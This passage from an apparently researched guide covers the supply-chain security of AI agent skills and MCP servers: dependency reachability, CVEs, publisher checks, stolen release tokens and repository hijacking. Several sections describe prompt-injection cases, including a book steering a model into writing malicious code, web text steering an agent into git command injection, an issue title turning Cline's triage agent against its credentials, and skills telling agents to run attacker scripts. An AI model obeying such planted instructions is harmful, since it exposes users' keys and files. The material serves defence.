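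Skill authors rarely fix vulnerable dependencies later. Six months after the first scan, the researchers rescanned the 1,279 vulnerable skills that ClawHub still listed. They could recheck 16,153 pairings of a skill and an advisory, so a skill with fifty old flaws counts fifty times. Of these pairings, 88.7% remained, and the author had upgraded or removed the dependency in only 1.7%. The remaining tenth presumably includes unpinned packages for which the scanner now picks a newer release. Over the same period, 55% of the rescanned skills had a new version, compared with 43% of all skills, so a recent release date is poor evidence that an author has dealt with known flaws.

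Copying makes this worse because a fix to the original skill doesn't reach the copies. The researchers found 2,538 groups of nearly identical skills, and about a fifth of these groups contained skills from several authors.

### Attacking the skills in a sandbox

The same team also tried to exploit 40 flagged cases in a sealed environment. They gave each skill fake credentials and a harmless payload containing a recognisable marker, and counted an attack as successful if the marker appeared in the skill's output or reached an outside address. The attacks succeeded for 21 of the 22 first-party flaws, three of the four credential leaks and none of the 14 dependency vulnerabilities.

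Flaws in a skill's own script are easy to reach because that script is the first code to receive the agent's input. One skill for reading e-books sends excerpts to a language model, asks for a Python function that finds the chapters, and runs whatever the model returns. An instruction hidden in the book can make the model include malicious code, which runs with access to the user's SSH keys.

The dependency attacks failed, in eight cases because the skill didn't import the library, didn't call the faulty function, or set the vulnerable argument itself. Three skills were flagged for a function in the image library pillow that evaluates formulas, and a fourth for a function in the XML library lxml, but none of the four calls the affected function. One JavaScript skill loads a patched copy of the package qs, and only another library uses the vulnerable copy. The last flaw, in the web library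 aiohttp, is reachable, but only a remote client can use it to make a server unavailable, and input from the agent can't trigger it.

The researchers chose just 14 cases, to cover different types of flaw, so they claim only a direction and not a rate. Even in a random sample, a true success rate of 19% would produce zero successes in 14 about 5% of the time (0.81^14). The manual review of 1,419 skills is much better evidence that reachable dependency flaws are rare.

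The sandbox also delivered its input straight to the skill, which a real agent may not do. In a test of a live agent on 200 flagged skills, the payload reached the skill's own flaw in only 5.0% of them. These results all come from one registry, and the totals of confirmed flaws are lower bounds because they exclude any vulnerability the first scan missed.

The researchers found 36 skills that had both a flaw in the skill's own code and a vulnerable dependency. They read the code of each and found none in which the flaw in the skill's own code gave an attacker a way to exploit the dependency. In all 36, that flaw already let an attacker run code.

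### Ranking by reachability or updating everything

These results support ranking alerts by reachability. Thirty-four skills have more than 50 advisory entries each, and a user who treats all of them as urgent will spend time on code that never runs. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* recommends that registries rank first-party alerts above dependency alerts and, before notifying a skill's author, exclude packages that the skill never imports. Updating a dependency can also break the extension, and occasionally the new release is itself malicious.

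The first reason to update anyway is that, unless the update causes trouble, it takes less work than finding out whether it is needed. Two experienced researchers spent about two person-months reviewing the alerts in the study, including those for other kinds of flaw. A fixed version nearly always exists, and installing it often takes a minute.

Reachability also depends on how someone runs the software. BadHost (CVE-2026-48710) is a flaw in Starlette, a Python web framework on which many AI services are built, including some MCP servers. Each web request names the host it is meant for, and Starlette joined that name to the requested path without checking the name. A question mark in the host name could make the security check apply to a different path from the one the server then served. In *BADHOST* (2026), OSTIF, which arranges security audits of open-source software, gives the example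 of a server that refuses a request for an administration page when the host name is "foo" but allows it when the host name is "foo?". OSTIF published the details because people were slow to install the fix, Starlette 1.0.1. It also objected that the official severity rating badly understates the effect on software built on Starlette.

The flaw doesn't matter for a local skill that merely lists Starlette in a copied requirements file, but on a networked server it may let a stranger run the server's tools. *Security Advisory* (2026), from the cloud company Anyscale, tells customers that the update is urgent for applications that protect pages in the affected way and "hygiene" for the rest. Networked servers are not rare. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites an estimate of over 21,000 MCP-related addresses on the public internet in May 2026. The 3.0% from ClawHub shouldn't be applied to these servers,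 because it is based on the assumption that all hostile input comes through the agent, whereas anyone can send a request to a public server.

Attackers have exploited flaws of this sort. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities with evidence of real attacks. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* reports that on 2 September 2026 the agency added flaws in Starlette and in LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to language models. There may be little time to investigate a flaw before attackers use it. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*, reports that attackers exploited an earlier flaw, which exposed LiteLLM's database, within days of its disclosure in April.

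For someone installing one extension, updating is the better default whenever a working fixed version exists. Checking whether the vulnerable code is reachable is worth the effort when there is no fix, when the update breaks something, or when there are too many vulnerabilities to fix at once. The result also determines how quickly to act.

### Vulnerabilities in MCP software itself

The low reachability rates apply to libraries in an extension's dependency tree. But if the flaw is in the MCP server itself, or in the program that connects to it, the vulnerable code is often the code that handles input from the agent or a stranger.

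The best-known case is mcp-remote, a small program that lets applications limited to local MCP servers use remote ones. When a remote server requires a login, it sends the address of its login page, which mcp-remote opened without checking. On Windows the address passed through PowerShell, which runs commands, so the user's computer would run a command that a hostile server had put in the address. On macOS and Linux the attacker could start programs but had less control over them. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) rates the flaw 9.6 on the ten-point CVSS severity scale and thanks the maintainer for a prompt fix. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* reports more than 437,000 downloads, though one user may download a package many times.

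A severity score of 9.6 reflects how bad a successful attack would be much more than how likely one is. An attack on mcp-remote required the victim to connect to a hostile server, or to a legitimate one over an unencrypted connection that someone else could alter. CISA, in an assessment included in MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), rated the technical impact "total" but recorded no known exploitation and judged that attackers could not automate the attack. The risk was low for a user who connected only to one trusted server over an encrypted link, but someone trying out servers from a public directory had good reason to update that day.

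Anthropic's mcp-server-git, the official MCP server for the version-control system git, passed tool arguments to git without cleaning them, so text planted in a web page could lead the agent to supply an argument that ran a command. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) lists three Critical flaws in this server. It also describes a flaw in the TypeScript SDK that let a malicious web page reach an MCP server on the user's computer. Flaws in an SDK spread widely because 81.1% of the applications that Majeed and colleagues studied, across all languages, communicate with servers through an official SDK.

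Two cases from 2026 involve checks and previews that developers add for convenience or safety. LiteLLM let users preview an MCP server before saving it, and the preview request could include the command that starts the server. The Hacker News (2026) reports that anyone with an account could therefore run commands on the host, and that attackers were doing so by June. The newest case, from 2 December, is in mcp-fetch-server, which retrieves web pages for agents. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) traces the flaw to the functions meant to reject dangerous addresses. An attacker could make the server request addresses that only it can reach, such as pages on an internal network (server-side request forgery). OffSeq rates the severity at 9.2 and knows of no exploitation.

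| Software | What an attacker could do | Affected versions | Fixed in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mcp-remote | Run commands from a hostile remote server | 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 | 0.1.16 | JFrog |
| MCP Inspector, the official testing tool | Run code on the developer's machine | Before 0.14.1 | 0.14.1 | GitHub Advisory Database |
| figma-developer-mcp, which reads Figma designs | Run commands through unchecked input | Before 0.6.3 | 0.6.3 | GitHub Advisory Database |
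| mcp-server-git | Run commands and leave the permitted repository | Before 2025.12.17 | 2025.12.17 | He and colleagues |
| LiteLLM | Run commands on the host with any account | 1.74.2 up to, but not including, 1.83.7 | 1.83.7 | The Hacker News |
| TypeScript SDK, server package | Receive another client's answers | 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 | 2.3.0, plus a code change | KIberblick |
| mcp-fetch-server | Make the server request internal addresses | 1.1.0 up to, but not including, 1.2.0 | 1.2.0 | OffSeq |

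The fix for mcp-remote came faster than average. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) followed 53 reported flaws in 45 open-source MCP servers. The flaws that maintainers fixed took an average of 37.3 days to fix after disclosure. The unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended, so their final delay can only be longer. A typical fix was substantial, changing about 204 lines in three files.

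Some fixes don't work. Shi and colleagues could still exploit the flaw after 4 of the 41 repairs they examined. In October 2026, IBM disclosed a similar case in Langflow, a tool for building agents. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) explains that Langflow's earlier fixes had shortened automatic login sessions, but anyone who requested one still got full administrator access. A version number above the "fixed in" line is good evidence that the maintainer tried to fix the flaw, and usually that the fix worked.

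For servers without a fix, Shi and colleagues propose adding security warnings to the tool descriptions and having the model reconsider each call. In their tests with GPT-4o, this cut successful attacks from 56.6% of attempts to 0.04%. It may be a useful stopgap for a company that controls its own agents, but it doesn't fix the flaw, and GPT-4o is far behind the models people now use.

MCP servers have far more flaws than the number of published CVEs suggests. He and colleagues found only 24 confirmed MCP vulnerabilities in the CVE database up to February 2026. *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) reports that by October, researchers had verified 253 flaws in just 118 servers. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) reports at least one weakness in 191 of 222 Python servers (86.0%), but most of these findings come from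 automated code analysis rather than tested attacks, so many may be harmless or wrong.

Well-known publishers make this kind of mistake too. Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, a French government agency and an Indonesian city all had to fix the same request-forgery flaw in their own MCP servers, according to the researcher who reported it (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*). An empty list of CVEs for a little-used server probably means that nobody has looked for vulnerabilities in it.

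It is better to search for known vulnerabilities by package name than by protocol name. When He and colleagues searched CVE records for "Model Context Protocol" and "MCP", 72 of the 108 valid records they retrieved were unrelated to the protocol, since "MCP" is also an abbreviation in chip packaging and Linux drivers.

### An order of triage

The following order puts the checks that are quick, or that can rule out an extension altogether, before those that require reading code.

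1. Look for advisories that report a malicious release. The databases list these alongside ordinary flaws, and the ClawHub researchers had to set three aside. Reachability is irrelevant here, because malicious code can run during installation. Anyone who has already installed the release should remove it and replace every password and key it could have read.

2. Deal with flaws in the extension's own code and in the MCP software it runs on, together with anything in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Update before the first use. If a serious flaw has no fix, choose another extension or run this one without access to anything valuable.

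3. Find out whether other computers can connect to the extension. If they can, flaws that bypass a login or crash a server are urgent even when they sit deep in a library. Most of them can wait if the extension runs only as a local program, and KIberblick notes that the October flaws in the TypeScript SDK don't affect local servers of this kind.

4. Set aside packages that the extension never imports. The name in the code sometimes differs from the package name (Python code imports pillow as "PIL"), and a package may also be in use through another library, so the search has to include both.

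5. For each remaining alert, read the advisory for the faulty function and the input that triggers it. Flaws that run code, expose files or leak credentials come first, especially where the input comes from strangers.

6. Update everything else when convenient and scan again. Read the advisory for any extra step, since a new version number may not be the whole repair.

Suppose the scan of receipt-sorter reports two flaws. One, with a severity of 9.8, is in the part of pagetext that writes PDFs. The other, with a severity of 7.5, is the flaw in fontmap that lets a malformed font run commands. The script extract.py only reads PDFs, so nothing the agent passes to it reaches the first flaw. But it opens receipts from strangers, and pagetext passes any unusual fonts in them to fontmap. The user should fix fontmap before processing another receipt, and can leave pagetext for the next routine update.

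## Checking who publishes an extension and who can change it

Updating fontmap removes a known flaw, but it also installs everything else the maintainer put into the new release. An advisory database lists a malicious release only after someone has discovered it, so until then the user depends on whoever can publish the software. Many registries and marketplaces mark some publishers or extensions as "verified", but they use the word for different checks.

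### What "verified" can mean

Someone who sees the word next to receipt-sorter might take it as an answer to any of these questions:

1. Does the publisher control the account or web domain that the entry names?
2. Is the publisher the company or person that the name suggests?
3. Was the file that users install built from the public source code?
4. Has anyone reviewed the code, and if so, which version?

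A registry can automatically check that a publisher controls a particular account or domain. The publisher logs in through GitHub, or adds a given text to the domain's public DNS records, which only someone who runs the domain can edit. But anyone who opens the GitHub account "acme-tools" can pass this check, whether or not they work for a company called Acme. A domain is better evidence than an account name, since users can often confirm a company's domain from an invoice or an existing login page.

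A blue tick on Microsoft's Visual Studio Marketplace, which distributes add-ons for code editors, means that the publisher has proved ownership of a domain and has had an add-on listed for at least six months. It does not mean that anyone has reviewed the publisher's code.

The third question is about provenance, a record of where a file came from and how it was built. An npm package can contain code that is missing from its public repository, because an author can upload the package from a laptop. To rule this out, the author can have GitHub's build service produce the package. The service then signs a statement, called an attestation, that names the repository and the build instructions. Most skills have no build step, so an installer that copies a skill's folder from a repository gives the user the same files that anyone can read there, unless someone changes them in between.

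An extension can have good provenance and still contain bad code. For example, a password stealer whose source is public can have a flawless attestation. Reviewers check the code itself, but only the version they see, and they miss whatever the extension fetches later. The Air Security researchers got their skill through review by waiting until afterwards to add the payload to an outside web page.

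Older software registries combine these checks in different ways. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a registry of AI agents, notes that Maven Central, the main registry for Java, requires a cryptographic signature on every file. A signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved the file, which helps reveal a change of publisher but doesn't identify who holds the key. CRAN, the registry for the statistics language R, and Apple's App Store rely instead on strict manual review, which npm, PyPI and most extension registries lack.

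### What the extension registries check

| Registry | Evidence about the publisher | Evidence about the code |
|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | Proven control of a GitHub account or domain | None from the registry itself |
| ClawHub | An account more than a week old (early 2026) | Three scanners, upload checks and moderators |
| Skills.sh | The GitHub account that owns the repository | Audits by partner companies |
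| SkillsMP | The GitHub account that owns the repository | None from the registry itself |
| Claude Code marketplaces | The owner of the repository that holds the catalogue | Depends on the marketplace |

In the official MCP Registry, a server's name shows which check its publisher passed. Publishing under a name such as io.github.alice/receipts requires control of the GitHub account alice, and com.example/receipts requires control of example.com. If the server is an npm package, the publisher must also put the server's registry name inside the package, which prevents a stranger from listing someone else's package as their own. If a server claims to come from a bank, the bank's own domain in the server's name is much stronger evidence than a GitHub account with the bank's name in it.

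ClawHub requires less proof of identity but scans the code. Because its version records never change, a scan result applies to the same text the user later installs. On Skills.sh, the author can edit the repository after an audit, so the user needs to know which revision the auditors examined.

SkillsMP and the smaller index skills.rest build their listings by crawling public repositories. In January 2026, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found no central vetting at either. A skill's author may not know it is listed, so a listing there is no evidence about the publisher.

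Claude Code marketplaces differ from all of these because anyone can create one by putting a catalogue file in a repository. The operator is often one person, without the review team that the word "marketplace" suggests. Adding a marketplace therefore means trusting both its owner and the author of each plugin.

### The fifteen clean releases of postmark-mcp

Postmark sends email for other companies' software. In September 2025 the security company Koi discovered that postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through Postmark, was copying every message, including password resets and invoices, to the package's developer. The first fifteen releases had worked normally, but version 1.0.16 added a single line of code that made the developer a hidden recipient of each outgoing email.

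This is the standard example of an author who turns malicious. A reviewer who read all of version 1.0.15 would have found nothing wrong, and anyone whose configuration fetched the latest version would have received the change automatically.

Fifteen releases were hardly a track record, though, because they came out within two days. The Hacker News reported that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released version 1.0.16 on 17 September. A publisher can release as many versions as they like, so the dates, which npm displays beside each version, were more informative than the count.

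The package would also have failed an identity check from the start. The developer had copied the code of Postmark's MCP server from GitHub and published it on npm under the same name. Postmark had no part in the npm package, and a user who followed the links on Postmark's website would have reached the GitHub repository. Outsiders can't tell whether the developer planned the theft from the first upload, but users could have avoided it without knowing that.

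### Eighty-five brands from one publisher

Liu and colleagues provide the best measurement of how common impersonation is among malicious skills. They collected 98,380 skills from SkillsMP and skills.rest in January 2026, searched the instructions and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, such as reading access keys or running a downloaded script, and found 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate in a sealed environment with fake credentials, watched its network traffic and file access, and found that 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers reviewed each of these separately and confirmed a skill as malicious only if both agreed.

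They found 157 malicious skills, about one in 630. One publisher was responsible for 85 of them (54.1%), each imitating a different brand, across 15 industries that included finance and healthcare. The publisher reused one template, changing the parts that users see but leaving 26 lines identical in every skill. These included the slogan "Your credentials, your choice", next to an assurance that credentials never leave the user's machine. The same files contained instructions for the agent to download and run a script from the attacker's server.

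A familiar brand in a skill's name is therefore no reason to trust the skill, and it deserves some suspicion in a catalogue without identity checks. Users can start from the company's own site and look for a link to the extension, a check that would also have worked for postmark-mcp. If there is no link, the extension is unofficial at best. Comparing a few skills by the same publisher would also have exposed this campaign, since 85 unrelated companies are unlikely to share one skill author and the same sales text.

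Attackers also imitate individual skills. Liu and colleagues found a near-exact copy of a legitimate skill for PowerPoint files, with three lines added to the original 484. The added lines were instructions to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to an outside server. Someone reading only the copy could easily mistake the backup for a sensible feature, but a line-by-line comparison with the original would have shown the addition.

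The counts are uncertain because Yang and colleagues rechecked what appears to be the same list of 157 skills and could confirm intent to harm in only 95. The large publisher's share of those 95 could be anywhere from 24% (23 skills), if it published all 62 of the doubtful ones, to 89% (85 skills), if it published none of them. The registries removed all 157 skills after receiving the report. Liu and colleagues cite this as evidence of accuracy, but it is weak evidence because a registry has little reason to defend a listing that researchers have called malware.

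The total may also be too low. The researchers rechecked 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed, and about 8 of these (1.9%) were real attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. At that rate, they would have missed roughly 80 attacks among the 4,130. Another 93.2% of the rechecked candidates contained triggers that had not fired within the 60-second test. The researchers didn't establish how many of those would have done harm.

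A publisher account doesn't always correspond to one person, either. Three accounts published one family of malicious skills, using the same packages and infrastructure. Blocking or checking only one account would have missed the other two.

### Stolen release credentials at Cline and Cursor

Checking the name carefully defeats impersonation, but not a stolen credential, which lets the attacker publish under the real name. Several parties can usually change what reaches a user's machine: the author, anyone else with write access to the repository, anyone who holds a publishing token, and the operator of the registry or of any server that stores copies.

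Cline is an open-source coding agent that many people install from npm. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of its command-line program. The package and account were both genuine, but the attacker had added an installation script that installed OpenClaw, the agent that ClawHub serves. About 4,000 people or automated systems downloaded the release in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it. The harm was limited because OpenClaw isn't malware, but the attacker could have used the same script to install malware instead.

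The theft was possible because Cline used an AI agent to sort incoming reports on GitHub. Eight days earlier, the researcher Adnan Khan had publicly shown that text in a report's title could make this agent run commands and eventually expose the project's publishing credentials. Cline removed the agent and began replacing the credentials, but one npm token stayed valid. A user who relied on Cline's good record as a publisher would have installed the bad release with confidence.

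npm has since added a type of token that would limit such a theft. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes a token that lets an automated system submit a release but not publish it. A maintainer then has to approve the release with two-factor authentication. The protection is optional for now, though npm plans to end direct publishing with tokens that bypass two-factor authentication in January 2027. It also has a gap. A stage-only token can still move the labels that npm attaches to versions, such as "latest". A thief couldn't release new code with it but might be able to point new users to an old version with a known flaw.

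The marketplace in Cursor's editor takes add-ons from Open VSX, a public registry, and serves them from stored copies. On 29 October 2026 an attacker replaced the stored copy of Anthropic's Claude Code add-on with a malicious one, leaving the publisher's original release unchanged. The marketplace offered the malicious copy under the real identifier, Anthropic.claude-code, for about eleven hours. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, at most 5,000 users were affected. The add-on extends an editor rather than an agent, but agent plugins that pass through a marketplace's own servers are vulnerable to the same attack.

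The malicious copy sent details of the computer to the attacker, added the attacker's SSH key to the user's list of accepted keys, and tried to open a tunnel for remote access. The remote login could not have worked on most machines because the add-on lacked administrator rights. Cursor still told affected users to replace their credentials, and warned that uninstalling the add-on would leave some of the attacker's scripts running.

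Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the marketplace attack to Fireworks, an outside company that Cursor used to train and run models. Fireworks exposed an access key, which the attacker used to copy records of old coding sessions. A few of those records contained unredacted credentials, which the attacker used to get into some of Cursor's internal tools. There the attacker obtained the credential for the marketplace's stored copies. Users could not have discovered this chain by examining the add-on or Anthropic.

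Checking the publisher would not have exposed the change in this case, because Anthropic is a real company, it controls the identifier, and the copy on Open VSX was clean throughout. Only comparing the delivered file with the original, for example by fingerprint, would have revealed it. Few people would do that by hand, so the editor or installer should do it. Even afterwards, the version number alone was a poor guide to which copies were affected, since Cursor's first notice named only version 2.1.313 and the later account added 2.1.312.

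### A flaw in npm's Trusted Publishing

In response to its incident, Cline moved its npm releases to Trusted Publishing, which doesn't use long-lived tokens. The maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow file may publish the package. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed identity token, and npm exchanges it for a publishing credential that expires within minutes, leaving a thief very little time to use a stolen copy.

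*npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that researchers at Bloom Security found a flaw in how npm recognised a package's repository. GitHub gives every repository a permanent number, which stays the same if the owner renames or transfers it, and includes that number in the identity token. npm compared only the repository's name. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository without updating npm, the old name could become available. Anyone could then create a repository with that name, add a workflow file with the right file name, and publish new versions of the package.

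Bloom demonstrated the whole attack on a package of its own and counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million downloads a month between them. That is several hundred each on average, so most were probably small. Many MCP servers are small npm packages too, so the risk is still relevant to someone choosing one. GitHub blocks the reuse of a repository's name if it had more than 100 clones in the week before its owner renamed or deleted the account. Bloom says it counted only packages whose old names were free to claim. Nobody knows whether an attacker used the flaw.

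A release published this way also had a valid attestation. It correctly named the repository that the package came from, but that repository now belonged to somebody else. Comparing the name with earlier releases wouldn't necessarily help, because the attacker's repository has the name that the maintainer gave up. The repository's permanent number would differ, but users rarely look at it.

On 2 October 2026 GitHub announced that a new Trusted Publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes with it, and that the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. Zorz notes that GitHub's statement does not make clear whether configurations already used to publish before the change received the same protection. Until GitHub clarifies this, a package whose repository has moved is worth checking more closely, even if its provenance is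 valid.

Provenance is still useful because it rules out a release built on a laptop from code nobody else can see, and it gives investigators a place to start. Before October 2026, however, an attestation was only as reliable as the maintainer's control of a name.

### What an author's record is worth

The best evidence on this comes from *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, which used an automated screen to flag possible flaws in 22,301 ClawHub skills that contain scripts. Skills by authors with three or more skills had lower odds of being flagged (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.87), after adjusting for the amount of code, the number of dependencies, the programming language and whether the skill had an installation script.

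The difference is real but small. If a skill by an author with one or two skills has a 10% chance of being flagged, then at an odds ratio of 0.79 the chance for a more experienced author's skill is about 8.1% (confidence interval 7.4% to 8.8%). A user who chose only experienced authors would still encounter most of the flagged flaws.

The researchers also checked the 848 skills that the screen had flagged for dangerous code paths and could confirm flaws in only 315 (37.1%). Authors with several skills may write safer code, or they may write code that sets off fewer false alarms, and the published analysis can't separate the two. The threshold of three skills is also low, since ClawHub's authors averaged 2.8 each.

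Some of the least careful authors are prolific. One copied an outdated requirements file into 40 ClawHub skills. An author who works from a template repeats its mistakes in every skill made from it, so those 40 skills may be only one piece of evidence about that author's habits.

The odds ratio does not apply to malice, which the study deliberately left out. A long list of publications can be a bad sign when checking for malice. One account in the ClawHavoc campaign uploaded 677 skills, and the brand impersonator had 85, so both would count as experienced under a threshold of three. The developer of postmark-mcp had 31 other packages on npm, according to The Hacker News.

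An author's record is more informative if it would have been hard to fake. Years of releases and a public history of discussing problems with users are harder for an impostor to produce than a burst of uploads. Evidence that an author has fixed known flaws is especially useful, because ClawHub authors rarely update vulnerable dependencies. But even an excellent record doesn't prevent a takeover, and may attract one, since an attacker who steals a trusted project's credentials gains access to its users.

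### Projects with a single maintainer

Security advice often treats a single maintainer as a warning sign. The figure most specific to MCP is from Chi's *Every 10th MCP server is one person*, which reports that roughly 10% of the servers in Archestra's public catalogue have a solo maintainer. Archestra, which published the piece on its site, sells a platform for controlling MCP servers.

Chi's description of the data makes this figure doubtful. Archestra scores each server on several criteria, including its number of contributors, and Chi describes the servers in the lowest-scoring tenth as typically having one contributor. A lowest tenth contains 10% of servers by definition. If the headline figure comes from that tenth, it isn't a count of solo projects, and many more could rank higher. The article gives no other method. It also doesn't measure whether servers with one maintainer have more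 flaws or are taken over more often.

Pautsch and colleagues likewise say that many projects depend on one person, but they don't measure how many agent extensions do. They draw on the npm study by Zimmermann and colleagues, which focused more on concentrated control than on a shortage of maintainers and found that a small number of accounts could change most packages. The two concerns differ in scale, because a maintainer account behind a popular library may expose thousands of extensions, while a solo project with fifty users puts only those users at risk.

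Chi supports the argument with past npm incidents. In 2018 the maintainer of event-stream handed the package to a stranger, who added code to steal cryptocurrency. In 2021 an attacker with stolen access published a malicious version of ua-parser-js. The event-stream case fits the worry about solo maintainers, since a tired volunteer with no colleagues may be glad to give a project away. But an attack like the one on ua-parser-js could also happen to a team. Cline and Cursor both had paid staff, and attackers still got malicious or unauthorised code to their users.

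Adding maintainers can increase the risk that someone publishes a hostile release from a stolen account. Suppose each account has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. With one maintainer, the chance of a hostile release is 1%. With five maintainers who can each publish alone, it is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%. If every release needs approval from two of the five, an attacker has to steal at least two accounts, and the chance drops to about 0.1%. The 1% is invented and real thefts are not fully independent, but the example shows that the rule for approving releases matters more than the number of maintainers.

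A second person may also notice a mistake or a strange change before release, and can keep the project going if the first person leaves. A long list of contributors doesn't guarantee either benefit. GitHub's contributors page shows who has written code, including people who only fixed one typo, but not who can publish. The list of maintainers on a package's npm page is closer to what the user needs, though it doesn't include tokens held by automated systems.

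Chi advises treating a three-month-old project by one person like a script from a stranger's forum post. That is sensible for a server that can read email or query a company database, but mostly because the project is new and nobody has checked it. If receipt-sorter had one maintainer who had answered bug reports for four years, and its script were short enough to read in ten minutes, a user would have more reason to trust it than a month-old project with six contributors, any of whom can publish without the others reviewing the change.

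## Checking whether an extension has been abandoned

An extension is abandoned when nobody able to release a new version is looking after it any more, which can happen even after a maintainer has answered bug reports for years. Flaws discovered after that point stay in the extension, though they harm a user only if an attacker can reach them. If the maintainer also gives up the account, a stranger may be able to claim the extension's old address and use it to send new users any code.

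### Flaws that outlive the maintainer's interest

Anthropic published an MCP server for PostgreSQL databases as an example for developers. The server was meant to let agents only read data, but Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes a flaw that let an attacker run any database command. Anthropic had already deprecated the server in July 2025 and archived its repository, making the repository read-only. In August, people were still downloading the server's npm package 21,000 times a week.

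A fix exists, but it is in a fork, which is a copy of the code that somebody else develops. Users who switch to the fork also switch to a new publisher, so they have to repeat the checks on who controls the code.

Trend Micro, a security company, found a similar flaw in Anthropic's example server for SQLite databases and reported that there were no plans for a patch. Anthropic had labelled the code as unsuitable for production use and archived it in May 2025. By then developers had copied it more than 5,000 times. A copy can look active, with recent commits (recorded changes), and still contain the flaw.

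Skills spread by copying too. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) used the history of SKILL.md files on GitHub to work out which repositories had copied skills from which. Only 20.9% of copies adopted a later edit to their source. Seddik contrasts this with earlier research on ordinary code files, where copies adopted security fixes from the original in 47% to 84% of cases. The figures aren't fully comparable, because many edits to a skill have nothing to do with security and a copy's owner may skip them on purpose. The method also tends to credit a large catalogue as the source, and it identified the true source in only 26.7% of the cases where an installer had recorded it.

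The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but an active original is poor evidence that anyone maintains a copy. A user who found receipt-sorter in someone's collection of skills should check whether that collection is still maintained and compare its copy with the original.

### How a stranger takes over an old address

A GitHub address consists of an account name and a repository name. Repository hijacking exploits the fact that account names can change hands while registries and users go on trusting the old address. With receipt-sorter it could happen like this:

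1. Alice publishes the skill at alice/receipt-sorter, and a registry that only indexes repositories stores that address.
2. Alice renames the account to alice-dev. GitHub redirects visitors from the old address to the new one. According to GitHub's *Repository redirects are here* (2013), the redirect also works for the git commands that fetch code, so installation still succeeds and nobody notices the outdated entry.
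3. A stranger registers the free account name "alice" and creates a new repository called receipt-sorter. GitHub then stops redirecting.
4. The next user runs the install command from the registry and receives the stranger's files, under the old listing.

If Alice deletes the account instead, the link breaks. Anyone can take the name after 90 days, according to GitHub's *Personal account reference*, and a stranger who does so can make the link work again. In both cases, people who already have the skill keep Alice's version until they update or reinstall it. A local MCP server is more exposed if its start command fetches the code from the repository at every launch.

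GitHub prevents some of these takeovers by blocking reuse of the names of repositories that had more than 100 clones (downloads) in a week. According to GitHub's *Username reference*, the block also covers repositories that automated workflows used more than 100 times in the week before the change, and those containing an action listed on GitHub's marketplace.

Many extensions are too small to qualify for this protection. The count also covers only a single week, so downloads from last year, or through the redirect after Alice's name change, don't help a skill qualify. GitHub retires only the combination of account name and repository name, so a stranger can still register "alice" and publish other repositories there, and presumably new servers under io.github.alice in the official MCP Registry.

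Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to bypass the block. SecurityWeek describes one, since fixed, in which an attacker created the repository and renamed the account at almost the same time.

Here too, a repository's permanent number is a better check than its name. *Repository References in server.json*, in the MCP Registry's documentation, suggests using the number to detect a repository that someone has deleted and recreated. Users of GitHub's command-line tool can look up the current number with `gh api repos/OWNER/NAME --jq '.id'` and compare it with the one in the registry entry, if the entry includes one. The number stays the same when an owner transfers the repository, so it doesn't reveal a sale.

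### Seven abandoned repositories behind 121 skills

In *Context Matters* (2026), Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues tested whether attackers could hijack real skills this way. In March 2026 they collected listings from ClawHub, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, another index of skills on GitHub. Where an account name had become free, they registered it and typed the old repository name into GitHub's form for new repositories, which shows whether GitHub has retired the name. They stopped before creating a repository, which left the existing redirects intact.

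They found seven repositories that a stranger could have claimed, with 121 listed skills between them.

| | Skills.sh | SkillsDirectory |
|---|---|---|
| Claimable repositories | 5 | 2 |
| Skills that point to them | 77 | 44 |
| Most stars on one of these repositories | 48 | 159 |

Most of the skills had few users. On Skills.sh, which publishes download counts, the median skill had 25 downloads. The most popular had 2,032, so GitHub's threshold can miss a skill with a substantial audience.

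Seven is a minimum because the researchers tested only repositories with at least five stars, as registering accounts can't be automated. Abandoned repositories with fewer stars are probably more numerous and less likely to have had 100 clones in a week.

The design of the two indexes contributes to the problem. Skills.sh adds a skill when somebody downloads it with the registry's command-line tool, if the tool's usage reporting is on. The author doesn't have to register the skill and may not know there is an entry to correct after a name change. The tool then fetches the files directly from GitHub. SkillsDirectory offers downloads from its own site, but its command-line tool also went to GitHub. ClawHub distributes the files itself, so taking over an author's old GitHub address doesn't change what ClawHub users install. Holzbauer and colleagues reported the problem to the affected platforms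 and recommended ClawHub's approach. They have kept the seven repositories' account names so that nobody else can use them.

### Claimable accounts behind MCP servers

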